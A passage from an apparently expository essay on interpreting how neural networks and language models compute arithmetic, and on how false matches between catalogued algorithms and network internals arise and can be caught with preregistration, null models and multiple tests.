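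For about half of the networks, the ρ-set account also gave no guarantee. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many did deviate from the account. In some, the neurons did not share one direction u, and these networks had higher losses and larger weights. In others, some pairs of vectors had no neuron, perhaps because the network was approximating the sum as Yip and colleagues had described. Yet all 100 networks had both the matrix structure and the coset structure, so a researcher checking for either one would have reported a match even in networks whose overall mechanism nobody had explained.

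A failed proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the program has to use the worst case for everything an explanation leaves open. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been too pessimistic when they translated the coset account. The causal tests, by contrast, could appear to support a wrong explanation. Stander and colleagues had supported their account with interventions, but when Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network that could not be using the coset method, the results still appeared to support it.

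### Which accounts are rivals?

Two matches are rivals if they predict different results for the same measurement on the same part of a network. The clock and the pizza are rivals about what enters the MLP, where the clock predicts a circle and the pizza predicts a disc, but they predict the same cosines coming out. As late as November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* described the learned algorithm as trigonometric identities. This fairly describes the scores but leaves open how the network obtains them.

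Quadrature explains how the MLP carries out one step of the pizza algorithm, so the two accounts are compatible. The approximate remainder account describes both methods more abstractly, so evidence for it cannot show which one a network uses. Abstract accounts fit more networks partly because they include less detail about each one. Before adding such an account to a catalog, a researcher should be able to name a result that would count against it, such as the number of frequencies growing in proportion to the modulus.

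Matrices and cosets are two properties of the same neurons, not rival explanations or different levels of description. They looked like rivals because each group of researchers explained the whole computation in terms of the property it had noticed. Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's input weights have both properties exactly when they come from a ρ-set, so combining the two partial matches would have led to the better explanation. A catalog could encourage researchers to combine partial matches by recording what each entry leaves unexplained.

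Familiar mathematics helped with all of these discoveries but also delayed some of them. Chughtai and colleagues used representation theory to work out which matrices to look for, but it also made dimension seem like the natural measure of complexity. The number of vectors predicts the networks' preferences better. Fourier analysis made the circles in modular addition easy to see, but it obscured the method that networks use for modular multiplication. In earlier studies, networks trained on multiplication appeared to use nearly every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that this resulted from using the Fourier transform for addition. When a network trained modulo 113 was analyzed with the transform for multiplication, only a few frequencies appeared.

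The network in that study uses discrete logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 = 3² and 4 = 3⁴, multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1. The network can add the exponents in much the same way as other networks add numbers. The catalog entry for modular addition would have been nearly right, but its signature would have failed because researchers were measuring frequencies with the numbers in the wrong order.

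Even the smooth waves in these accounts are idealised. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) found that ReLU networks trained on modular addition learned input weights closer to square waves, which jump between two values. The output phase still equalled the sum of the two input phases, as expected. This held even in networks trained on so many wrong labels that they answered only 0.40% of problems correctly. Idealised networks built from their phases reached 95.8%. Comparing outputs would have ruled out the algorithm, even though the weights already contained most of its structure.

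A catalog could list every frequency for modular addition and every irreducible representation of a group, but researchers could not tell from it which ones a particular network will use. For addition, *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces each neuron's frequency to its random starting weights. For groups in general, *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that researchers still have to examine the trained network to find out which representations training selected.

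## When only part of the model fits: arithmetic in language models

The networks that use the clock and pizza algorithms learned a single task, whereas a pretrained language model learns to add while learning to predict all kinds of text. Since 2024, researchers have described addition in such models in several ways, each of which fits part of what the models do: as rotation around a helix, as a mixture of slow and fast waves, as a large collection of heuristics, and as a rough estimate combined with an exact last digit.

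### Column addition in a small transformer

The obvious catalog entry for addition is the school method, which adds the columns from right to left, carrying where needed. Computer hardware often uses a parallel version, because waiting for each carry is slow. A column of two digits can produce a carry (if the digits sum to 10 or more), pass on a carry from its right (if they sum to 9) or stop one. Combining the effects of neighbouring columns is associative, so a prefix scan can find all the carries in a logarithmic number of rounds.

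Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found pieces of this method in a one-layer transformer that they trained only to add five-digit numbers. Its training covered 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have relied on memorised answers. It outputs the answer from left to right, so it cannot work out the lower digits first and carry from them, as a person would.

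For a digit in the middle of the answer, the model uses three attention heads that attend to different columns. One adds the two digits in the column itself, ignoring any carry. Another detects whether the next column to the right produces a carry or sums to 9, and the third detects whether the column after that produces a carry. Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its average. On questions that need no carrying, replacing the output of the head that adds the column raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while replacing that of either other head raised it only to 0.08.

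A rule that uses only the two columns to the right can handle 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to 9. In 445 + 555, the carry has to pass through two such columns, so the rule would write 0 in the thousands column instead of 1. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and confirmed that the model had a high loss on such sums. The model runs a truncated version of the textbook method, and we can predict which inputs will fail if we know where it stops.

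Even in this small model, some of the computation remains unexplained. Quirke and Barez assume that the MLP stores an answer for each of the 60 possible combinations of the heads' results, but they did not test this. They also could not work out how the model computes the leading digits, which it learns faster than the middle ones.

### Slow waves and fast waves

Many language models encode a number such as 36 as one token, so they have no separate columns to work through. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) to add numbers up to 260, and it reached 99.74% accuracy. They then split each layer's contribution to the scores of the possible answers into waves along the number line. Waves with long periods raise the scores of all numbers near the right answer, while waves with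 short periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, raise the scores of all numbers that leave the same remainder as the right answer when divided by the period.

Removing each kind of wave from different parts of the model had very different effects on accuracy.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without slow waves in the MLPs, the model still got the last digit right, but its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. The MLPs therefore supply most of the information about the answer's size, and attention most of the information about its last digit. The experiment doesn't show how the model turns the waves for two numbers into the waves for their sum.

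The waves came from pretraining. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on addition from random weights, it developed no fast waves, reached only 94.44% accuracy, and was often off by one. Giving GPT-2 small the number embeddings of a pretrained model raised its accuracy from 53.95% to 100%.

*Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that the way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects whether it develops circular representations. A model that writes its answer in several tokens has to compute sums modulo 1,000, and it develops these representations even when trained only on addition. If every number is a single token, the outcome depends on the optimizer, the procedure that updates the weights. A catalog entry for addition should therefore specify which kind of tokenizer it applies to.

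### Rotation around a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that pretrained models use the clock algorithm. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, three open models with 6 to 8 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They fitted the activations for a number a with

$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right]^\top$$

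where C is a fitted matrix. A straight line combined with one circle makes an ordinary helix, and this version has four circles sharing one line.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. To test the first step, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number and patched in the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the result.

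Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two helices into one. The clock and pizza algorithms differ in this step, so the evidence supports circular inputs and outputs better than it supports the clock in particular. In Llama, the helix for the sum explained less of the model's behaviour, and they think it probably uses a modified algorithm. The helix for the input also did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including integer division, so the models probably store more about numbers than the helix contains.

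### Neurons as heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama 3 models, and reached a different conclusion. They used activation patching to locate a circuit for arithmetic, then examined its neurons one at a time. In Llama-3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the model were enough to recover most of its arithmetic performance.

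They plotted how strongly each of these neurons responded to every pair of numbers. One fires when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180. Others respond to an even first number, a particular remainder or a pattern of digits. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of some plausible answers, and the right answer scores highest because many neurons raise its score. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics". An automatic procedure assigned 91% of the most important neurons to at least one type of heuristic, counting a match when the inputs that most activated a neuron overlapped enough with those expected under the heuristic.

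Removing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the relevant problems from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Removing heuristic neurons that applied to a particular problem did far more damage than removing the same number that did not.

The account explained the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected that the model might fail on problems covered by too few heuristics, but the problems it got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right. Together, these neurons contributed only slightly less to the right answer on the failed problems. The researchers note that they defined the types of heuristic themselves, so the types may not match the distinctions the model uses.

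In a follow-up, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the neurons depend on the problem's format. They gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected over 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

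The neurons are clearly shared, but the repair is weak evidence that they work as heuristics. Naganna and colleagues copied activations at the last position starting from layer 16, where a probe can begin to read the answer, so the copying may have just transferred an answer the model had already computed.

### Working through 36 + 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the sum 36 + 59 through Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with a more interpretable approximation made of "features", then drew graphs of which features activate which others. One path combines "near 36" and "near 60" to get a sum near 92. A second path looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and the two results together give 95.

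The lookup feature is also active outside plain arithmetic. In one citation, it helped the model predict 1995 as the year in which volume 36 of a journal appeared. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good causal evidence for the last-digit path, but it comes from individual prompts, with no estimate of the share of additions that the two paths explain. The graphs also describe an approximation of the model more directly than the model itself, and they do not show how the model detects that a citation calls for addition.

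Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had found the answer. Claude said it had added the ones and carried the 1, but the graph did not show that method. A model's own explanation is therefore a poor guide to which catalog entry to test.

In the helix account, the same sum consists of adding angles.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
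| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, or 95 plus a multiple of 100 |

Suppose each circle scores a candidate by the cosine of its distance from the correct angle, and all four circles count equally. Then the correct answer, 95, scores 4, while 85 and 105 score 3.81, and 94 and 96 score only 1.12. The highest-scoring wrong answers are off by exactly 10. GPT-J's errors fit this pattern, since 45.7% of its wrong numerical answers were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high.

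We can tell the accounts apart by changing 59 to 54. The units digits then sum to 10, the smallest sum that produces a carry.

| Account | How it gets 95 from 36 + 59 | Expected errors on 36 + 54 = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Columns with a noisy carry | 6 + 9 produces a carry, and 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | More errors than before, mostly 80 |
| Rotation, or slow and fast waves | The waves for 95 line up | 80 or 100, about as often as 85 or 105 before |
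| Rough size and last digit | Near 92 and ending in 5 | 80 or 100 if the size estimate is too far out; a wrong last digit if the lookup for 6 + 4 fails |
| Heuristics | Neurons for various ranges and remainders favour 95 | No general pattern; depends on which neurons respond to 36 and 54 |

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a related test on GPT-J. If lost carries caused the answers that were 10 too low, those errors should have been more common when the units digits summed to 10 or more. They were not, so noisy carrying is an unlikely explanation for this model. The researchers instead suspect that the errors arise in the step that reads the answer from the helix.

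### Adding months in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. Because the model represents the months on a circle, a researcher with a catalog would naturally have guessed that it adds modulo 12 instead, like the networks in the previous section.

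They traced the calculation with distributed alignment search, which learns which directions to swap. Just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping either the month or the number of months to add gave the expected answer over 95% of the time. The result appeared immediately after that MLP, but probes could not reliably find the circle of months at that position until layers 22 to 25.

Patching worked in both directions. When Feucht and colleagues inserted the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model usually answered February. When they inserted the result of a months question into an ordinary sum, the model never gave a month, and in over 60% of cases it gave the predicted number or that number plus 100. The extra 100 makes sense if the model represents numbers with waves, because adding 100 doesn't change any wave with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100.

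The same experiment explained some of the model's mistakes. The model often failed on questions such as "twenty months after October", but patching showed that it had computed the right sum in 63% of the interventions on wrongly answered months questions. In those cases, the model made its mistake when converting the sum back to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues did not analyse.

About 0.2% of the neurons in the layer 18 MLP (28 in all) perform most of the addition. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Keeping them and removing all the other neurons in that MLP gave 86% accuracy.

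Each of these neurons looks much like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics. For example, one neuron responds when an even number and an odd number make an odd sum. But the neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the outputs of each group add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on the circle for that period. Removing just the two neurons with period 2 shifted probability to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity.

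How the neurons combine the two inputs is less clear. Llama's MLPs multiply two signals inside each neuron, which could supply the products that the clock needs. On questions about months, days and hours, each signal carried a different input in about 17 of the 28 neurons. In ordinary addition, both signals carried both inputs in all 28. Feucht and colleagues therefore came closer than earlier work to explaining the missing step, but did not derive a multiplication rule from the weights.

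### A noisy algorithm or a collection of heuristics?

A model that makes mistakes could still be running a general algorithm imprecisely. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, make this case for Qwen3-4B, which they tested on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They define a "carry potential" for each position p:

$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}, \qquad \text{carry} = \lfloor \Phi_p \rfloor$$

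Here $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits in the column j places to the right. If the next two columns sum to 14 and 11 and there are no others, the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and rounding down gives a carry of 1. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates this quantity with some random error before rounding. An error of 0.05 makes no difference at 1.51, but at 1.02 it can change the carry from 1 to 0.

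As predicted, the mistakes clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number. Probes could recover the correct digit in many cases where the model wrote the wrong one, and a check that compared the decoded column sum with the decoded carry potential corrected some of these errors. The researchers treat a digit that is one too low as a lost carry, which assumes that the model added the column correctly. They checked this assumption separately, and the clustering doesn't depend on it. Their account describes how the model rounds the carry potential but not how the model computes it.

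*AI-rithmetic* (2026) found a similar pattern in several models' answers to long additions. It assumes that a model can go wrong only at certain "close" carries, each with the same independent chance of failure. If that chance were 2%, a model would get through 15 such carries without a mistake about 74% of the time. In problems with exactly 15 close carries, this one-parameter formula fitted the number that some models got right before their first mistake. Several models did better at the last close carry than the formula predicted. *"Close enough?"* (2026) investigates whether noisy carries also explain errors in multiplication.

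These results suggest that imperfect accuracy is poor evidence against an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues contrast the failures of their heuristics with the reliability of a true algorithm, but a noisy algorithm would also make errors. A list of neuron types does not rule out an algorithm either. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 10 will fire for particular last digits, and one that responds to a slow wave will fire over a range of values. The clock would therefore produce many of the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found.

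Other neurons fit the clock less well. Some respond to particular digit patterns, and some only when the two numbers are equal. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to that operation. Llama-3-8B probably uses some specialised rules, even if waves organise much of its addition.

The two explanations predict different errors when the digits change but the carry potential does not. The pairs 6 + 4, 7 + 3 and 8 + 2 all sum to 10, so in otherwise identical problems a noisy carry should fail equally often on each. If the model uses a collection of heuristics, one pair could be much harder than the others because different neurons respond to it. A researcher could run this test on any model using only its outputs, then check whether the neurons for the harder pair are weaker.

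Intervening on a whole group of neurons is also informative, because an algorithm specifies how their outputs combine and a list of heuristics does not. Feucht and colleagues used ordinary addition to train probes for the waves, then used those probes to set the hidden sum in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers moved to the intended targets, as expected if the model uses the same wave-based method for all of these tasks. However, they had to amplify the signal to ten times its normal strength, so other parts of the model probably also influence the answer.

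For Llama, the evidence currently favours a wave-based method, carried out by neurons that look like heuristics, plus some additional rules. A noisy carry fits Qwen's errors better, perhaps because Qwen writes long answers digit by digit. A single catalog entry for "addition in language models" would not cover both.

### What the percentages leave out

Nikankin and colleagues report that their circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This figure describes the circuit of attention heads and whole MLPs, before the researchers sorted any neurons into heuristics. The underlying measure is the right answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer, not the share of problems the model gets right. If the right answer scored 19.2 and a wrong one had the highest score, 20, the ratio would be 0.96 even though the model would answer incorrectly.

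A percentage can also mislead when it is a share of another percentage. Kantamneni and Tegmark kept about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, which was enough to answer 80% of the problems in their test. Replacing those neurons' inputs with fitted waves retained roughly 75% of that performance, or about 60% of the problems. Their patching experiments used only problems that GPT-J normally gets right, which are 80.5% of the total. If these percentages can be multiplied, the fitted neurons reproduce correct answers to a little under half of all the problems.

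Excluding problems the model gets wrong makes patching results less noisy, but it also removes the cases where rival algorithms differ most. An account that fits every correct answer may not predict whether the model will answer 80 or 100 when it gets 36 + 54 wrong.

Feucht and colleagues' 86% is a narrow result because they removed neurons from only one MLP and left the rest of the model intact. Most of the lost accuracy came from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that their selection had excluded some neurons with long periods. Other researchers could look for the rest of the mechanism in those neurons.

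## How false matches arise and how to catch them

An algorithm can pass every test a researcher sets even though the network computes its answer some other way. This can happen because both methods would produce the same test results, or because the search for matching activations is so flexible that it would succeed with almost any algorithm. A researcher who tries enough catalog entries will also see some pass by luck, and one who has found an elegant answer may stop looking for reasons to doubt it. Fixing one of these problems often does little to fix the others.

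### Tests that several algorithms pass

XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. One way to compute it is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true, then return true if either check succeeds. The two methods always give the same output, but their intermediate values differ. For example, if only the first input is true, both checks succeed in the first method but only one succeeds in the second.

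Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, because a network that small can be searched exhaustively. They tested two candidate algorithms and tried every group of neurons as the location of each intermediate value. Both algorithms reached a perfect IIA, with 159 different mappings between them, excluding those that were only narrower versions of others. The researchers also found 85 circuits within the network that compute XOR on their own, with an average of 536 ways to label each circuit's neurons as logic gates.

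In repeats of the experiment with other starting weights and network sizes, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. The median number of mappings rose from 8 with two neurons per layer to 3,700 with five.

XOR is an unusually weak test. Apart from the noise that the researchers added, it has only four possible inputs, which give 16 pairs of inputs between which to swap a value, so a wrong algorithm has very few chances to fail. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates, so richer behaviour probably does rule out some explanations. It does not always leave just one. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers.

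Researchers can run the same circuit search several times and compare the results, even though nobody can list every explanation of a language model. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a sequence of tokens that had already appeared once in the prompt. For each model, the researchers ran an automatic search three times on each of five token sets, four ranging from rare to common and one mixed, and obtained 75 circuits in total.

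The circuits contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't by themselves show that the models copy rare tokens by a separate method, because connections that the search had found for only one set of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections that most sets shared were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one set also worked when the researchers swapped them into runs on another.

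A test that finds no difference may be insensitive, so Makou and colleagues also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Their tests distinguished these two mechanisms, but could still have missed accuracy differences of about one or two percentage points in the Pythia models.

This problem is milder than the one in the XOR networks, where incompatible algorithms fitted perfectly. In the Pythia models the circuits differ, but there is no good evidence that the algorithms do. Finding different circuits is not enough reason to add separate entries to a catalog.

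Measured accuracy also depends on the scoring method. Some researchers keep every outgoing connection of each component in a circuit, instead of only the connections that the search selected. In the Pythia models, this raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Searches that can fit almost anything

Before measuring IIA, a researcher has to decide which part of the activations represents each variable. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of the activations that should place each variable in a few of the new coordinates. But the definition of a causal match does not require a rotation. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens when the search may use any reversible transformation.

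They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task. The theorem has four further assumptions, which ordinary networks roughly meet:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list is endless.
- Each layer gives every input a different activation vector.
- Every output is reachable from some activation vector in each layer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

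Roughly, the transformation can then act as a lookup table. Every input has its own activation vector, so the transformation can map each vector to the value of the algorithm's variable on that input. After a swap, the reverse transformation can return a vector that makes the network produce the algorithm's output. The transformation then implements the algorithm, which the network may not implement at all.

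The theorem shows only that such a transformation exists, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. The model had to name the recipient in sentences where one person gives something to another. The candidate algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the two names. Flexible transformations reached an IIA of 100% on Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. In the largest model, with 410 million parameters, a flexible transformation scored almost perfectly throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. A rotation's score followed the model's accuracy more closely.

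The trained transformations worked on new sentences but failed when the sentences contained new names. Testing an alignment on new names is therefore an easy way to check it. A network that uses the order of the names should process unfamiliar names in the same way, so an alignment that works only for the names it was fitted to has probably memorised them.

Restricting the search to rotations rules out the lookup table. It also assumes that the network stores its variables along straight directions, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to justify that assumption. They note that rotations sometimes score higher than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that a rotation can learn part of the task too.

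Even a single direction can mislead. Suppose that a layer has two neurons. The first is 1 on prompt A and −1 on prompt B, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 on both prompts, but the output would rise if it became positive. This layer plays no part in telling the prompts apart. If we copy the whole activation vector from A into the run on B, (−1, 0) becomes (1, 0) and the output stays the same. Now suppose we copy only the part that lies along the diagonal direction $v = (1,1)/\sqrt{2}$:

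$$(-1,0) + \big[(1,0)\cdot v - (-1,0)\cdot v\big]\,v = (-1,0) + (1,1) = (0,1)$$

The second neuron is now 1, a value it didn't have on either prompt. The output changes as if the layer already carried the difference between the prompts.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and found it in practice. On the task of naming the recipient, they used distributed alignment search to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to hold the position of a name, although earlier analysis had given that layer a negligible role. Patching the direction reduced the gap between the two names' scores by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer increased the gap by 8%.

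Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues, who had helped develop the search method, replied in 2024 that such effects can still be meaningful. If patching a direction changes the output predictably, the explanation helps with prediction and control, and it may reveal causal structure that the network does not normally use. Both sides agree that patching changes the output, but a catalog match is a claim about what the network computes on ordinary inputs, and the objection by Makelov and colleagues is the stronger argument about that claim.

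Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how often a learned direction does more than the whole activation vector. Let Δ be the difference between the two activation vectors, and let w describe how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. For small changes,

$$\text{whole vector: } w\cdot\Delta, \qquad \text{best single direction: } \tfrac12\left(w\cdot\Delta + \lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\right)$$

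In the two-neuron example, Δ is (2, 0) and w is (0, 1), so the whole vector has an effect of 0 and the best direction has an effect of 1. The two expressions are equal only if w and Δ point the same way. A search that rewards larger effects moves towards the second expression, whatever the network does with the activations.

In six small language models, directions learned in the usual way had a significantly larger effect than the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 combinations of sentence part and layer. At one word of a film review, for example, the whole vector moved the model's answer by 9% of the full difference between its answers to two versions of the review, and the learned direction moved it by 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of the whole vector, most of the excess disappeared.

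IIA has the same weakness. At about half of those 16,489 places, the learned direction also produced the intended answer significantly more often than the whole vector did. This excess does not prove that a direction is wrong, because Makelov and colleagues also found a direction that they validated with several other experiments, and it too had a larger effect than the whole vector.

### Trying many entries

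Suppose that a catalog has 50 entries and that each wrong entry has a 5% chance of passing a test. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that the catalog contains the network's true algorithm, which would pass 95% of the time. The expected number of correct passes is then 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. On average, 49.7 entries are wrong, and they add 49.7 × 0.05 = 2.485 expected passes. Only about 10% of the expected passes are therefore correct, even though the test rejects 95% of wrong entries.

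Requiring an entry to pass several independent tests helps a great deal.

| Tests to pass | Expected correct passes | Expected false passes | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.285 | 2.485 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.124 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.257 | 0.006 | 98% |

The 98% figure holds only if a wrong entry has an independent chance of failing each test. This isn't true of related algorithms, because they share intermediate values, as the Hillis-Steele and tree-shaped scans do. If a network runs one of these scans, the other will pass every test that checks only the values they share.

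Suppose that one of the wrong entries is such a relative and passes each test 95% of the time. After three tests, it adds 0.857 expected false passes, and the share of passes that are correct falls from 98% to 23%. A hundred more tests of the same kind would leave that share at 23%, because the true algorithm and its relative fail them equally often, so separating the two requires a test on which they differ.

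The tests can also be correlated, perhaps because all three rely on the same misleading layer. If a wrong entry that has passed one test then passes each of the other two half the time, 29% of the entries that pass all three are correct.

Statisticians often deal with many comparisons by making each one stricter. Dividing 5% by 50 gives a permitted false-pass rate of 0.1% for each entry. If the true algorithm still passed 95% of the time, about 85% of the expected passes from a single test would be correct. This protects against chance matches, but not against algorithms that pass because they are similar to the true one.

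There are also more chances for an accidental match than there are entries in the catalog. Geiger and colleagues ran 154 experiments on BERT for just one family of hypotheses, and with a false-pass rate of 5%, about eight would succeed by accident. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) applies the same reasoning to methods of measurement. Trying one method after another until one succeeds is a search, and the eventual success is not evidence.

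### Elegant answers and confirming tests

A textbook algorithm is attractive because it explains many observations with a few rules. Méloux and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people prefer a single coherent explanation and want a definite conclusion. In the networks they studied, researchers could not use simplicity to choose between explanations, because many were about equally simple. They ask whether a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node.

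A catalog makes false matches more tempting because its entries are all tidy. Many trained networks are messier, including Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing transformer, so a match without exceptions may mean that the researcher tested only the easy inputs.

Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for supporting evidence. In 1960 Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find it by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "numbers that go up by two" might try 8, 10, 12 and hear that it fits. But the actual rule was any three increasing numbers, so this test can't show that the guess is wrong. Only 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had tried about 1.8 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for the others.

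Language models have the same habit, which matters if they are to propose or test explanations of networks. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models similar puzzles, then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first asks for a triple that is the opposite of the last one in some respect. The second asks the solver to track two rules, one of which covers everything the other excludes. The prompts raised the average success rate from 42% to 56% among the six models that reasoned at length before answering. For the five that answered directly, the first prompt raised the average from 19% to 25%, but the second lowered it to 13%.

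The strongest model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, improved only from 73% to 78%, so newer models may need less help. The puzzles also favoured people and models that try to disprove their guesses, because most of the hidden rules were broad. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge that if the true rule is narrower than the guess, an example that fits the guess can also refute it.

Testing a network on inputs where the favoured catalog algorithm and all its rivals predict the same result can't show which of them the network uses, just as trying 8, 10, 12 in Wason's 2-4-6 task can't show whether the rule is "numbers increasing by two" or "any increasing numbers".

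### A protocol for testing a match

A researcher can guard against all four problems by taking the following steps in order.

1. Fix the tests, the thresholds and the places to look before seeing any results. Eftekharizadeh divided the data into one part for developing methods, another for choosing settings such as the layer, and a third for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh also chose each layer by what it represented, not by whether an intervention worked there.

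A fixed threshold is useful only if a wrong explanation could miss it. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) set four numerical thresholds for an explanation of a small transformer that tracks nested brackets. McCann reports that, within a single network, three of the four tests passed more or less automatically because of how the explanation and predictions were constructed. The explanation missed the threshold on the fourth, the only real test, by a factor of 1.74. Setting a fixed threshold takes almost no computing time, but testing against it uses up data, and the researcher has to report a near miss as a failure.

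2. Add "none of these" and some heuristics to the list of candidates. In the example with 50 entries, "none of these" starts with a probability of 70%, far ahead of any single algorithm. It makes no predictions of its own, so it should win whenever no entry clears the thresholds. It is there for cases like Li and colleagues' unlisted parity method.

Heuristic entries are rules that get most ordinary inputs right, such as the distance threshold that He and colleagues found in place of breadth-first search. The main work in writing them is thinking of plausible shortcuts and working out what each would look like inside the network. A language model could draft the entries quickly.

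3. Run the same tests on null models. These include networks with random weights, networks trained on scrambled labels, and searches for a variable whose values someone has shuffled. The null has to go through the same fitting procedure as the real search.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment shows why a comparison with random directions alone can fail to catch a false match. Language models became much more likely to choose a particular wrong answer when a sentence said that an expert had chosen it. The experiment tested whether the models used this hint again when they explained their answers. In one model, a direction fitted to the hint had a clear effect on the explanation, larger than that of random directions with matching geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled hints reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect.

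One null run is not enough because results can vary widely between runs. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) examined a method that attributes biased answers to particular attention heads. Alam removed ten random sets of heads for comparison, and the outcome ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 depending on the set. Researchers can also use null models to estimate the false-pass rate, which the example assumed was 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a researcher needs 59 null runs with no passes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

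Null models are the step that takes the most computing time, especially if each run involves training a network. Comparing a learned direction with the whole activation vector takes much less. Tanyel and Ayvaz's version needs at most five patched runs for each pair of inputs. Researchers also need a positive control, like the one Makou and colleagues used, to show that the tests can detect a mechanism that is there.

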